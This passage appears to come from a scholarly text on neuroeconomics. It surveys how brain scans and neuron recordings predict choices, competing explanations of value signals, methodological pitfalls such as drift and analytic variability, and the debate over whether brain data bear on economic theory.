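Later researchers tried to use more of the scan. A scan contains many thousands of voxels and an experiment only a few hundred choices per person, so some voxels will match the choices by chance. Alec Smith and his colleagues (2014) therefore used LASSO regression to discard most of the voxels and tested the rest on choices they had not used for fitting. They predicted 61% of choices within each person. A team led by Anita Tusche reported more than 75% in 2010, using an algorithm that learns from the pattern of activity within a region, but it only classifies each item as chosen or not and does not give a probability. These percentages are hard to compare across experiments because any method does better when fewer pairs are close in value.

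High accuracy doesn't show that a region represents value either. In *Appearance Matters*, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) predicted choices between food packages with up to 61.2% accuracy, using activity in regions that included the middle occipital gyrus, which processes visual information. If people tend to prefer brightly coloured packages, activity in a region that responds to colour will predict their choices even if it doesn't represent how much they want the food.

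### From a few volunteers to a market

A company usually wants to know how many people will buy a product, not which ones. Webb and colleagues show how measurement error can distort such forecasts, using the five lottery tickets in Levy's experiment. Each ticket offered a 50% chance of a prize from $10 to $30, and people nearly always chose a larger prize over the $10 one. With scans averaged over all participants, the uncorrected model predicted that raising the prize would increase demand by only 2% (prefrontal cortex) or 5% (striatum). The corrected model predicted roughly 10% and 20%, closer but still far too low.

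Several teams have nevertheless reported that brain scans of a small group predicted how a much larger population behaved. In one experiment, adolescents in a scanner listened to songs by mostly unknown artists. Activity in the ventral striatum correlated with the songs' sales over the next three years, but how much the adolescents said they liked the songs did not. In 2012 Emily Falk and her colleagues scanned smokers as they watched advertisements from three campaigns to help people quit. The campaigns ranked in the same order by medial prefrontal activity as by the increase in calls to a helpline, but the smokers' own judgements gave a different order. In 2017 Alexander Genevsky and his colleagues reported that activity in the nucleus accumbens predicted which crowdfunding projects would reach their targets, although the choices of the people scanned did not.

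Averaging explains how a signal that predicts individuals poorly could forecast a market well. Suppose a listener's response to a song has a part that all listeners share, with a variance of 1, and a part that is personal taste or measurement error, with a variance of 20. One listener's response has a correlation of only 0.22 with the shared part. The average response of 30 listeners has a correlation of 0.77, because averaging cancels out much of the personal taste and measurement error.

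However, averaging improves ratings in the same way, so it cannot explain why brain signals would forecast better than ratings. One possibility is that people's first emotional reaction to a product is widely shared, while their ratings and choices also reflect personal considerations, such as whether they can afford it. Another is chance, since these studies often forecast few products or campaigns. Three campaigns can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would be correct one time in six. In a convincing test, researchers would choose the brain region in advance and forecast many new products.

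### Decoding monkeys' choices from single neurons

Recordings from single neurons avoid much of the error in a BOLD signal. In *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications*, Rouse, Lupkin and McGinty (2025) used such recordings to explore whether a brain–machine interface, a device that turns neural activity into actions, could respond to what its user wants. Existing interfaces mostly respond to the movements a user intends.

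Researchers analysed recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of two macaques. The monkeys looked at two pictures, one after the other, that each stood for one to five drops of juice, and then pressed a lever to choose. A typical session had about 28 neurons and 620 trials. The researchers trained an artificial neural network to predict the choice from the neurons' spike counts, from 200 milliseconds before the monkey looked at the second picture to 400 milliseconds after, and rewarded the network for each correct prediction. On new trials from the same session, it was right more than 70% of the time on average.

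The monkeys almost always took the larger drink when the two differed by at least two drops, but the network's predictions on these easy trials were far from perfect. Two standard methods, a support vector machine and a simpler neural network, did about as well as the network. The accuracy is therefore probably limited by the recordings, which cover very few of the region's cells.

The network also did better than chance when both pictures stood for the same amount of juice. Rouse and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the network could detect changes in the monkey's subjective value from trial to trial. It might instead have learned a stable habit of the monkey's, such as a preference for one of the pictures or for whichever one the monkey saw second. Testing the network on repeated trials with the same two pictures in the same order would help separate these explanations.

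A useful device would also need to work quickly. Rouse and colleagues added a second network that forecast the neurons' upcoming activity, which allowed accurate predictions about 300 milliseconds sooner. This worked only when the second network also received information about which pictures the monkey was seeing. Since the pictures alone largely determine the choice on easy trials, much of the early accuracy may have come from that information.

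## Other explanations of value signals

Brain activity can predict choices without representing value, as activity in visual areas may have done for food packages. Value signals also appear in areas not expected to compare goods. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, note that expected reward changes firing even in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. They doubt that so many regions perform the same calculation. Value may instead adjust activity that serves another purpose, as when a cell that detects a shape fires more because the shape matters to the animal. Or the brain may contain several decision systems that each value options differently.

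*The problem with value* (O'Doherty, 2014) lists other things that a supposed value signal might reflect, including the identity of the expected outcome, the information a cue carries, the bodily reactions and movements that a reward triggers, and the attention a cue attracts. All of these tend to vary with value in an ordinary experiment, so researchers have to design situations in which they vary independently of value.

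### Salience, readiness to move and attention

One way to distinguish value from salience and motivation is to include punishments as well as rewards. Value falls from a large reward to a small one, and falls further for a punishment. Salience and the motivation to act are high for large rewards and for large punishments.

Matthew Roesch and Carl Olson used this difference in a 2004 experiment, reviewed in *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* (Bissonette, Gentry and colleagues, 2014). Monkeys had to remember a location and later look at it. Two cues at the start of each trial showed whether success would earn one or three drops of juice, and whether failure would bring a time-out of one or eight seconds. When they could choose, the monkeys preferred the large reward and avoided the long time-out. But either one made them try harder, and they made fewer errors and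 responded faster than when the stakes were small.

The average activity of 135 neurons in premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, was high when either the reward or the penalty was large, so it followed motivation rather than value. The average activity of 176 neurons in orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) was highest for the large reward, lower when both stakes were small, and lowest for the large penalty, an order that motivation and salience cannot explain.

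However, an average can hide cells that behave differently. *Separate Populations of Neurons in Ventral Striatum Encode Value and Motivation* applied the same logic to rats, with bitter quinine as the punishment for errors. Cells that fired more for both the cues and the reward mostly followed value. Cells that fired more for the cues but less for the reward better matched how hard the rats were trying. A scan of this region would combine the activity of both groups.

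Human brain scans show similar mixtures. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation* found that parts of the striatum, the anterior insula and the rostral anterior cingulate cortex tracked salience after controlling for value. Their responses were U-shaped, high for very good and very bad outcomes. *Motor Preparatory Activity in Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports that parietal activity before a movement tracked the absolute size of the stakes, whereas the striatum and OFC distinguished rewards from punishments. Parietal signals that rise with reward, like those in area LIP, may therefore partly reflect readiness to move.

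Testing with punishments does not rule out attention so easily, because animals also look longer at things they want. McGinty (2019), in *Overt Attention toward Appetitive Cues Enhances Their Subjective Value*, tracked the gaze of monkeys as they saw cues that predicted juice. The longer the monkeys looked at a cue, the more likely they were to lick in anticipation, but OFC activity did not account for this link. Earlier work had already shown that value signals in OFC change as the gaze moves towards or away from a cue. By contrast, *Reward salience but not spatial attention dominates the value representation* reports that OFC signals depend more on how strongly a reward attracts attention than on where the monkey directs its attention. To separate gaze from value, an experimenter can control how long each option is in view and vary the values of the viewed and unviewed options independently.

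### Fit with the current goal

In most experiments, people are asked to choose the option they like best, so the most rewarding option is also the one that fits their instructions. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) separated reward from fit with the instructions by asking people to pick the best of four consumer goods in some blocks and the worst in others (*Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*).

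Suppose someone rates the four goods 9, 5, 4 and 3. If they are asked to pick the best, the good they choose is rated 5 points above the average of the others. If they are asked to pick the worst, it is rated 3 points below. A region that compares rewards should respond positively in the first case and negatively in the second. A region that tracks how well the choice fits the goal should respond positively in both, because each choice follows the instruction.

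Thirty people did this in a scanner, and the researchers looked at the regions that the meta-analysis by Bartra and colleagues had linked to value. The signal in these regions rose with how much better the chosen good fitted the goal than the others did, but it had no detectable relationship with how much more rewarding that good was. Activity in the same regions also tracked the average reward value of all four goods, whatever the instruction. The regions therefore carried information about reward, but apparently not the comparison of rewards that earlier studies had reported there.

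Decision times changed in the same way. When all four goods were attractive, people were faster to pick the best but slower to pick the worst. An accumulation model with reward as its input predicts faster choices in both cases, while one with fit to the goal as its input reproduces the reversal. The pattern held when people received one of the products, so it was not just a result of hypothetical choices. Leng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Tug-of-War*, argue for wider models that also cover choosing the worst option, judging a whole set and declining to choose.

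A defender of value signals could answer that a person who follows the instruction "pick the worst" prefers, in that task, to pick the worst good. Revealed preference would then give that good the highest utility, and a signal that follows fit with the goal would count as a value signal. But the signal would no longer measure what the good is worth to its owner. Frömer and colleagues also point out that people choose easily and confidently when a good clearly fits the goal, and that this feels pleasant. Their design does not separate fit with the goal from these feelings.

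Moneta, Grossman and Schuck (2024), in *Representational spaces in orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, review an experiment in which people learned how many points different colours and directions of movement were worth. They then chose between moving coloured patterns, with a cue showing whether colour or movement counted on that trial. The researchers could decode both the points at stake and the feature that counted from vmPFC voxels selected for their response to value, even though the two kinds of trial had matching values. When the signal for the relevant feature was weak, the points attached to the irrelevant feature influenced vmPFC more. Voxels selected this way can therefore carry information other than value.

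### The case against a value scale

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, go further and doubt that the brain normally uses values at all. They define value as a single number for each good, on a cardinal scale shared by all kinds of goods. They accept that the brain can work out such numbers when it needs to, but deny that it usually chooses this way.

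Researchers infer value from choices, but choices also depend on habits, such as pressing the same button again, and on where a person looks. If researchers count all these influences as part of value, some value can explain any choice, and the concept adds nothing. If they exclude them, they need a measure of value that doesn't depend on choice, and none exists. Suppose that certain cells follow a monkey's preferences perfectly. To show that they carry value and not just preference, we would need a case where the two differ, and we have no way to recognise one.

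Hayden and Niv cite training that makes people choose particular items more often without any reward, and note that OFC activity changes with these preferences. They conclude that the activity does not follow economic worth. But someone who defines subjective value as whatever choices reveal can say that the training changed what the items are worth to the person. This evidence therefore counts more against the idea that people consult a fixed scale of value than against the weaker claim that the activity tracks preferences.

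Simple shortcuts can also produce the same choices. A person using the priority heuristic compares gambles first on the smallest possible gain, then on the chance of that gain, then on the largest gain, and stops at the first feature that differs enough. Without using utilities or decision weights, the heuristic predicts what most people chose in Kahneman and Tversky's two problems. In the first, the smallest gains are $2,400 for the sure option and $0 for the gamble, so the heuristic predicts the sure option. In the second, the smallest gains are both $0 and the chances of getting nothing, 66% and 67%, are too close to matter, so the heuristic predicts the gamble with the larger prize, $2,500.

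Shortcuts can also create something that looks like a value signal. When scout bees look for a new nest site, each scout checks, poorly, three or four of the about twenty features that matter and signals its impression to the swarm. The signals correlate weakly with the quality of the site, though no bee has calculated that quality, and the sites then compete for supporters.

The weakness of this part is that the priority heuristic makes no trade-offs. The monkeys that chose between bundles of juices traded one juice against the other along smooth indifference curves. A rule that stops at the first large difference would not produce such curves. Some other shortcut might, but a theory with many shortcuts to draw on can explain almost any choice. Hayden and Niv make the same complaint about value.

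### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

The third part of the argument is that an animal can learn a policy, a direct mapping from situations to actions. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated a simple example with two actions, left and right. The learner stores one number, W, and chooses left with probability

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−W))

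After each choice, W changes by

α × (2R − 1) × (a − P(left))

where R is 1 after a reward and 0 otherwise, a is 1 if the learner went left and 0 if it went right, and α is the learning rate. Let W start at 0 and α be 0.17. A rewarded choice of left raises W by 0.085, and the chance of going left rises from 50% to 52%. An unrewarded choice of right has exactly the same effect. The learner comes to prefer the better side, but W does not record how good either side is.

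A related method, the actor-critic model, does store some values. The critic learns how much reward to expect in a situation as a whole and calculates prediction errors. The actor uses these errors to make actions more or less likely. Hayden and Niv give the example of four actions that bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It has then settled on one of the two best actions and lost all information about the other three. If the brain works like this, dopamine could signal prediction errors without any cell storing the value of an action.

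Some experiments on people favour this account. In a 2015 study by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When they later had to choose between the option that won less often and the option that lost less often, they tended to choose the one that lost less often. A policy learner would do this too, having learned to pick that option and avoid the other. Hayden and Niv say that value learning cannot explain the choice, because an option that sometimes wins is worth more than one that sometimes loses. But a learner who stores values relative to what each situation usually brings would make the same mistake, so the result rules out learning of absolute values but not of relative ones.

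Policies also have trouble with new combinations of options. The rats in Gore and colleagues' experiment usually chose the picture that stood for the larger drink, even though they had learned the pictures one at a time. When only one response is possible, P is 1 and the rule above produces no learning, so it would have given the rats no basis for choosing. They must have stored something about how good each picture was, perhaps as the critic does, and used it to choose.

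### What the defenders answer

The best neural evidence for stable values is menu invariance. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that offer value cells respond to a juice the same way whatever the alternative is. Hayden and Niv reply that most other studies find the opposite. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, OFC cells responded weakly to a reward paired with a better one and strongly to the same reward paired with a worse one. Hayden and Niv see this as a sign of relative preference, which can exist only after a comparison.

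Timing may explain the conflicting results. Tremblay and Schultz kept the same pair of rewards for a block of trials, so the cells had time to adapt to the range of values on offer, while Padoa-Schioppa and Assad mixed the pairs from trial to trial. In both experiments, cells that encode relative preference should respond differently to a reward when the alternative changes, but slowly adapting cells should do so only in the first. The combined results therefore fit slow adaptation better than relative preference. They also mean that researchers cannot infer a good's value from a cell's firing without knowing what the animal has recently seen.

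Another argument is that a common scale saves effort. A person choosing among 20 goods needs to store only 20 values, but would need 190 preferences to cover every pair. Hayden and Niv answer that people can instead compare options one attribute at a time, and that they often search this way when they can choose what to look at. This answer only partly succeeds, because weighing a difference in sweetness against a difference in probability already puts the two on one scale. Only a rule that never trades one attribute for another avoids a common scale entirely.

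In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) think that people often follow such rules. In their example, a university compares a candidate who is better at research with one who is better at teaching. They argue that no higher scale determines how much teaching makes up for a given amount of research, so the choice depends on which value the university is focusing on at the time. They leave out gambles, which most of the neural experiments use, and accept that it is hard to prove that no common scale exists. There is also evidence for a common scale. In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that people and monkeys combine the appeal of advance information about a reward with the reward itself in very similar ways.

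People may also differ in how they compare options. Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek (2024), in *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions*, found that activity in the striatum matched the strategy that best explained each person's choices, either comparing whole options or comparing attributes. A drug that blocks dopamine weakened people's use of their main strategy. Assuming one strategy for everyone in an experiment would hide these differences.

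Hayden and Niv propose a direct test. If two cues each promise 0.1 ml of juice and are shown together for the first time, a value signal for the pair should match the signal for a single cue that promises 0.2 ml. This would rule out cells that follow the identity of the expected reward. Such cells are a real possibility, since Klein-Flügge, Barron and colleagues found in *Segregated encoding of reward-identity and stimulus-reward associations in human orbitofrontal cortex* that human OFC distinguishes between foods of equal value. The juice-bundle experiment comes close to this test, because many OFC cells fired equally for different mixtures that the monkeys liked equally, but it did not use pairs of cues that the monkeys had never seen together.

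### Drifting neurons that pass for action values

Even the correlation between firing and value may be an accident. Many studies have searched the striatum for cells that represent action values, the rewards an animal expects from each action, such as turning left. The reward probabilities usually stay fixed for a block of trials and then change. Researchers estimate the two action values from the animal's choices, using a learning rule like the one in the section on prediction errors, and count a cell as an action-value neuron if its firing varies significantly with exactly one of them. Typically, 10 to 40% of cells have met this criterion.

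Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates wandered at random, unrelated to the task. The standard test classed 42% of them as action-value neurons, the same share it found among simulated neurons that did follow an action value. The test treats trials as independent. But firing rates and action values both change slowly, so a session of a few hundred trials contains only a handful of independent rises and falls, and two slow curves often line up by chance. Doubling the number of blocks did not help. When the researchers paired the simulated action values with real recordings from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, the test classed 23% of the cells as action-value neurons.

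One proposed test compares how well each cell's activity fits the action values from its own session with how well it fits those from other sessions, which cannot have influenced it. In earlier recordings from the rat basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, this test reduced the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%. The new test is less sensitive than the old one, detecting 29% rather than 42% of the simulated cells that really encoded action values, but that difference is far too small to explain the drop.

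A second error is to mistake policy neurons for action-value neurons. The activity of a neuron that tracks the probability of going left should vary with both action values, in opposite directions. In noisy data, often only one of these relationships is significant, so the neuron looks like it encodes a single action value. In simulations, 38% of policy neurons looked like action-value neurons, even though the simulated learner had no action values.

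Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied with recordings from 27 rats and three monkeys. They confirmed that the simplest test wrongly counts too many unrelated cells as action-value neurons, then used four stricter tests that kept false positives near 5%. Three of these found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in seven of eight rat brain regions. The fourth, a comparison with other sessions, found fewer, but still more than chance in several regions, including the striatum and OFC. Shin and colleagues consider this comparison too strict for their data, because every session used the same four pairs of probabilities in a similar pattern, so the action values in one session resembled or mirrored those in another.

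Slow drift therefore cannot explain all the signals, but it is less clear whether they are action values. Shin and colleagues also examined the sum of the two action values, which is close to the value of the whole situation, and the difference, which is close to the policy. Many cells followed mixtures, and in five of the rat regions, including OFC and the ventral striatum, the sum and difference were more prominent than the individual action values. An actor-critic model needs only the value of the situation and a policy, so these results fit Hayden and Niv's account about as well as the standard one.

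To avoid the problem of drift, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein propose randomly mixing four sets of reward probabilities, each marked by a colour, and relating late firing to the true probabilities. In simulations, this method detected 59% of action-value neurons and misclassified 8.5% of neurons whose firing merely drifted, about the rate expected by chance. The same design can separate values from policies. Suppose left and right are rewarded 10% and 50% of the time for one colour, and 50% and 90% for another. The advantage of going right is the same for both colours, but each action has a higher value for the second. If the animal goes right equally often for both, a policy cell should fire equally for both, while an action-value cell should not.

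### From an active region to a mental process

Researchers also often infer a mental process from activity in a brain region, which Russell Poldrack called reverse inference in a 2006 paper. He used Bayes' rule to show how much the inference depends on what else activates the region. For example, in the shopping experiment by Knutson and colleagues, the insula was more active when prices were too high. The more other processes activate the insula, the weaker this is as evidence that paying hurts.

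His example was Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe involved in language. In a database of scanning experiments, it was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 that did not (8%). If we start with a 50% probability that a comparison involves language, seeing activity there raises it only to 69%. If we start at 20%, the activity raises it to about 36%.

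Reverse inference, which means inferring a mental process from brain activity, is weaker still for the insula, because the insula responds to large gains as well as large losses. The vmPFC is more selective, but it also responds to confidence and ease. A scan better supports a conclusion about a mental process when the experiment compares two conditions that differ in that process but match in others. Researchers can also train a program to recognise a process from patterns of activity, then test it on tasks that involve other processes. Reverse inference can still suggest hypotheses for further experiments to test.

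### One dataset and seventy analyses

Researchers may agree on what a signal would mean but disagree on whether it is there. In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave the same brain scans to 70 teams and asked each to test the same nine hypotheses. The experiment built on a 2007 study of loss aversion by Sabrina Tom and colleagues, who scanned 16 people as they considered coin flips between a gain and a loss.

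The new dataset had 108 people in two groups. For one group, as in the 2007 study, the possible gains ranged up to twice the largest loss. For the other, gains and losses covered the same range. The table gives the share of teams that reported a significant result:

| Hypothesis | Gains up to twice the losses | Equal ranges |
|---|---|---|
| vmPFC signal rises with gains | 37% | 21% |
| Ventral striatum signal rises with gains | 23% | 33% |
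| vmPFC signal falls with losses | 84% | 33% |
| Amygdala signal rises with losses | 6% | 6% |

The ninth hypothesis, that the amygdala responds more to losses in the group with equal ranges, also got support from 6% of teams. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, but for the first hypothesis in the table, two teams picked at random would reach opposite conclusions 47% of the time.

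No two teams analysed the data in the same way. They differed, for example, in how much they smoothed the images and how they corrected for testing many voxels. The teams' brain maps were often very similar before they applied a cut-off for significance, so part of the disagreement came from turning similar maps into yes-or-no answers. When the organisers combined the maps, they found significant agreement about which regions were active. Researchers who bet on the results beforehand, including some who had analysed the data, expected far more positive findings than the teams reported.

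The neural estimate of loss aversion is the response to losses divided by the response to gains, and most teams did not find the response to gains significant. If another analysis of the same scans halved the response to gains, the estimate of loss aversion would double.

Researchers can limit this problem by fixing the regions, smoothing and threshold before they see the data, and by publishing the full maps so that others can combine them. A fixed plan stops a team from picking the analysis that gives the result it hoped for, but another reasonable plan could still give a different result. To check for this, researchers can also run many reasonable analyses of the same scans and report how often the result holds.

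## What brain evidence can and cannot settle about a decision rule

Even if all seventy teams had agreed about a brain signal, an economist could still question its relevance to a theory of choice. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argue that a theory of choice makes claims only about choices, so brain data can neither confirm nor refute it. They do not claim that the neuroscience is bad. The version they published in 2008 became the best-known objection to neuroeconomics.

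### The case for ignoring the brain

Dean restates the argument in terms of functions. Let x be a person's circumstances, such as prices and income, and y what the person does, such as how much they buy. Economists want to know the function f that relates x to y. In the brain, one function, h, turns the circumstances into a neural state, and another, g, turns that state into behaviour, so f(x) = g(h(x)). If two accounts of these steps imply different behaviour in some circumstances, economists can tell them apart by observing choices. Otherwise, they have no reason to care which is right.

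Another argument is that economic models make no assumptions about the brain. In *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, a talk on their joint work, Gul and Pesendorfer compare two statements about risk aversion. Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *How Neuroscience Can Inform Economics*, trace much of risk aversion to fear responses in the amygdala. A finance textbook says that people are risk averse exactly when their utility function is concave. Gul and Pesendorfer hold that the statements do not compete, because the term has a different meaning in each discipline and is tied to different observations.

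Gul and Pesendorfer accept psychology as a source of ideas and object only to using brain evidence to reject economic models (Noahpinion 2015, an economics blog). Their example of the right method is David Kreps's 1979 work on flexibility. Someone who does not know whether they will want fish or steak tomorrow may prefer a restaurant that serves both to one that serves only one of them. Kreps turned this into two conditions on choices between menus. A larger menu is never worse, and if adding a dish does not improve a small menu, it does not improve a larger menu that contains the small one. He proved that people meet these conditions exactly when they choose as if they imagined several future moods, found the best dish on the menu for each, and added up the utilities. Researchers can test the conditions by observing choices between menus, without observing moods.

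Gul and Pesendorfer apply this standard to a theory by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which people feel gains and losses relative to a reference point. In the talk's version, the reference point is the option the person ends up choosing. Gul and Pesendorfer show that this theory allows the same choices as a fixed ranking that need not be fully transitive. For example, someone may be indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, but prefer x to z. Kőszegi and Rabin regard the feeling of loss as real, but in this version it adds nothing to what the theory predicts about choices.

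### Reasons to look anyway

The argument assumes that researchers could observe every choice that matters, but in practice they observe very few, because even 20 goods give more than a million possible menus of two or more goods. Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Economic Insights from “Neuroeconomic” Data*, accept Gul and Pesendorfer's criticisms as a test that any use of neuroeconomic data should pass. They answer that economists must choose among a huge number of possible models, and that data on how people decide can suggest which ones to consider. Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec hoped for more, and considered rebuilding economic theory on the findings of neuroscience as well as adding neural variables to existing models.

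Dean says that neuroscience has so far inspired surprisingly few new economic models, because economists or computer scientists had already considered most of the models it favours. He thinks the most promising exception is work on noisy choice and efficient coding.

Other critics question Gul and Pesendorfer's limits on what counts as evidence in economics. Harrison and Ross object in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics* that they exclude some variables about how people process information but not others, without good reason. Schipper (2009) argues in *How mindless is standard economics really* that standard economics already relies on evidence other than choices, because parts of it have content that no general choice procedure could reveal.

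Caplin and Dean answer the objection that economic models have no implications for the brain by writing theories that do have implications for the new data, such as their axioms for dopamine and their theory of search. Suppose that a shopper chooses x from a menu of x and y, but y when z is added. This violates the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, but the shopper may always prefer x and have failed to notice it on the longer menu. Choices alone cannot test this explanation, because any pattern of choices is compatible with a fixed ranking if options can go unnoticed.

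To test the theory, Caplin and Dean designed an experiment in which people mark the option they currently like best and can change the mark at any time. The computer pays out whichever option has the mark at a random moment, so people have a reason to keep the mark up to date. When someone moves the mark from y to x, they know that y is available, so they must prefer x. The theory requires that these switches never form a cycle, such as from y to x on one menu and from x to y on another. The method is the same as for dopamine, though the data are clicks on a screen instead of brain activity.

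### Two rules that agree on every pair

Neural data could also help to predict choices from menus that nobody has tried. For example, a menu might offer three phones, scored for quality and cheapness. The premium phone scores 9 and 2, the middle one 5 and 5, and the basic one 1 and 8. Under the fixed-value rule, a phone is worth the sum of its two scores, and the buyer takes the phone with the highest sum. Under the compromise rule, the buyer dislikes extremes, so a phone loses 0.2 from that sum for each point by which its quality differs from the menu's average quality, and likewise for cheapness.

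| Menu | Worth under fixed values | Worth under compromise | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium, middle | 11, 10 | 10.3, 9.3 | Premium under both |
| Middle, basic | 10, 9 | 9.3, 8.3 | Middle under both |
| Premium, basic | 11, 9 | 9.6, 7.6 | Premium under both |
| Premium, middle, basic | 11, 10, 9 | 9.6, 10, 7.6 | Premium under fixed values, middle under compromise |

The rules agree on any pair of phones because both phones are equally far from the pair's average and so lose the same amount. With three phones, the middle one can be close to the average while the others are far from it.

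Suppose researchers record from cells whose firing rate is twice the value of the premium phone. Under the fixed-value rule, the cells should fire at 22 spikes per second whatever the alternative. Under the compromise rule, they should fire at 20.6 when the alternative is the middle phone and 19.2 when it is the basic one. Divisive normalization predicts the opposite order, because the basic phone is worth less and so reduces the response less. If the cells fire less with the basic phone as the alternative than with the middle one, the recordings support the compromise rule, and the researchers can predict that the buyer will take the middle phone when offered all three.

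Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that the researchers should just offer all three phones, and that choice would be better evidence about the rule than the recordings are. The recordings help researchers choose which menu to try. The prediction could still fail, because a later stage of the decision may correct for the change in firing. In monkeys, OFC cells rescale their firing when the range of values changes, but the monkeys' preferences between juices stay the same.

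How much such a finding should change an economist's mind depends on what they already believed. Suppose the finding is four times as likely under the compromise rule as under fixed values. An economist who thought the two rules equally likely should now give the compromise rule an 80% chance, while one who gave it 5% should raise that only to about 17%. In a hopeful 2009 defence of neuroeconomics, Douglas Bernheim rejected the view that brain data are irrelevant in principle, but held that neuroeconomists still had to show that the data improve economists' predictions. As Dean explains, one can build a machine that calculates present and future rewards separately and still discounts exponentially, and another that calculates them in one place and discounts hyperbolically. The location of a calculation therefore does not prove which rule it follows, though it can make one rule more plausible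 to someone who thinks such machines unlikely.

Dean also suggests that knowing the process might help when circumstances change. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that a pattern fitted to past behaviour may break down when a government changes its policy, because people adjust. A model of the process might still hold after such a change. But the process may itself adapt, as value coding does when the range of rewards changes, so a model fitted to one environment may not hold in the next.

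### One rule, many mechanisms

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps it follows, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. A formal decision rule belongs to the computational level, while a recording of neurons belongs to the implementational level. The linking assumption has to connect the two, usually through an algorithm.

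Different algorithms can implement the same decision rule. A shopper might always look along the shelf from left to right and take the first soap that costs under $3, or the cheapest soap if none does. This shopper never ranks the soaps. But whichever soaps are on the shelf, as long as their order stays the same, the shopper chooses as if maximising a utility function that ranks the soaps under $3 first, from left to right, and then the others from cheapest to most expensive. Brain evidence that the shopper stopped looking after the second soap would refute the claim that they compared every soap, but not the claim that their choices maximise a utility function.

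Dean concludes that researchers can rule out a decision rule only by ruling out every process that could produce it. This is sometimes possible. Some theories predict that people who bargain over several rounds reason backwards from the last round. If the amounts at stake change from game to game, players can't do this without looking up the amount in the last round. In 2002 Eric Johnson and his colleagues hid the amounts behind boxes on a screen and recorded which ones players opened. A player who never opened the last round's box could not have been reasoning backwards by any process.

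A single circuit can also carry out many rules. A mutual inhibition circuit that selects the stronger of two inputs will choose the more valuable option if the inputs rise with value, the cheaper option if they fall as price rises, or the worst option if they reflect an instruction to pick the worst. So evidence that a region contains such a circuit is not enough to identify the decision rule. Researchers also need to know what the inputs represent.

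The philosophers Carl Craver and Anna Alexandrova (2008) think that neuroeconomics should explain choice by describing mechanisms that span these levels. They reject both the view that neuroscience will replace economics and the view that economics can ignore neuroscience. In their account, neuroscientists can use an economic model to work out what a group of cells might be computing, and economists can learn from facts about the cells that a model leaves something out. Explaining choice through mechanisms sets a higher standard than correlation, because a description of a mechanism should also predict what happens when someone interferes with a part. The experiments in which stimulating OFC pushed monkeys' choices towards the juice with the wider range came close to this standard.

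### Does the brain define utility?

Some neuroeconomists have used neural data not only to explain choice but also to say what utility or economic choice really is. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions*, reports the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli's objection that the neural version of utility adds degrees of freedom to the concept instead of pinning it down. Economists already had utility inferred from choices, and psychologists had utility as the quality of an experience. A diner might choose cake, say afterwards that fruit would have been more enjoyable, and have equal neural value signals for both. The neural measure would not settle which of the other two is the diner's true utility, and someone would still have to argue for one of the three.

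Petracca applies a similar criticism to the good-based model. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad concluded in 2006 that economic choice is essentially a choice between goods and not between actions. Petracca objects that this turns a finding about neurons into a definition that economists would have to accept. A customer choosing between two bottles of wine may pick them up, read the labels and ask for a taste, and these actions help the customer find out what the wines are worth. Petracca also cites evidence that some decisions do not require OFC, such as habitual ones or choices between a large and a small amount of the same reward. If economic choice were defined as choice that depends on OFC, the definition would exclude much of what economists study.

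Glenn Harrison's 2008 criticism of neuroeconomics is about evidence. He argued that the field could become valuable, but that its practitioners were overselling it and its contributions to economics were still only potential. He and Don Ross later defended one branch, which uses economic models to describe what groups of neurons do, against Gul and Pesendorfer. Their paper, *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, is more sceptical about the better-known branch, which runs behavioural economics experiments on people in brain scanners.

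Much of the evidence supports Harrison. The recordings from monkeys choosing between gambles mostly agreed with what their choices had already shown. Many analyses also treat estimates from choices as exact. If a person's discount rate k is 0.01, $40 in 30 days is worth $30.77 to them today. But if the choices fit any k from 0.005 to 0.02, it could be worth anything from $25 to $34.78, and an analysis of brain scans that uses only $30.77 will look more certain than it is. A researcher can fix this by estimating k and the neural response together, which carries the uncertainty over from one to the other.

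### Can a neural cause show that a choice was a mistake?

All choices, including sensible ones, have neural causes, so finding the neural cause of a choice does not show that it is irrational. If one pupil adds 17 and 25 and gets 42 while another gets 32, neurons produced both answers, and only arithmetic shows that the second is wrong.

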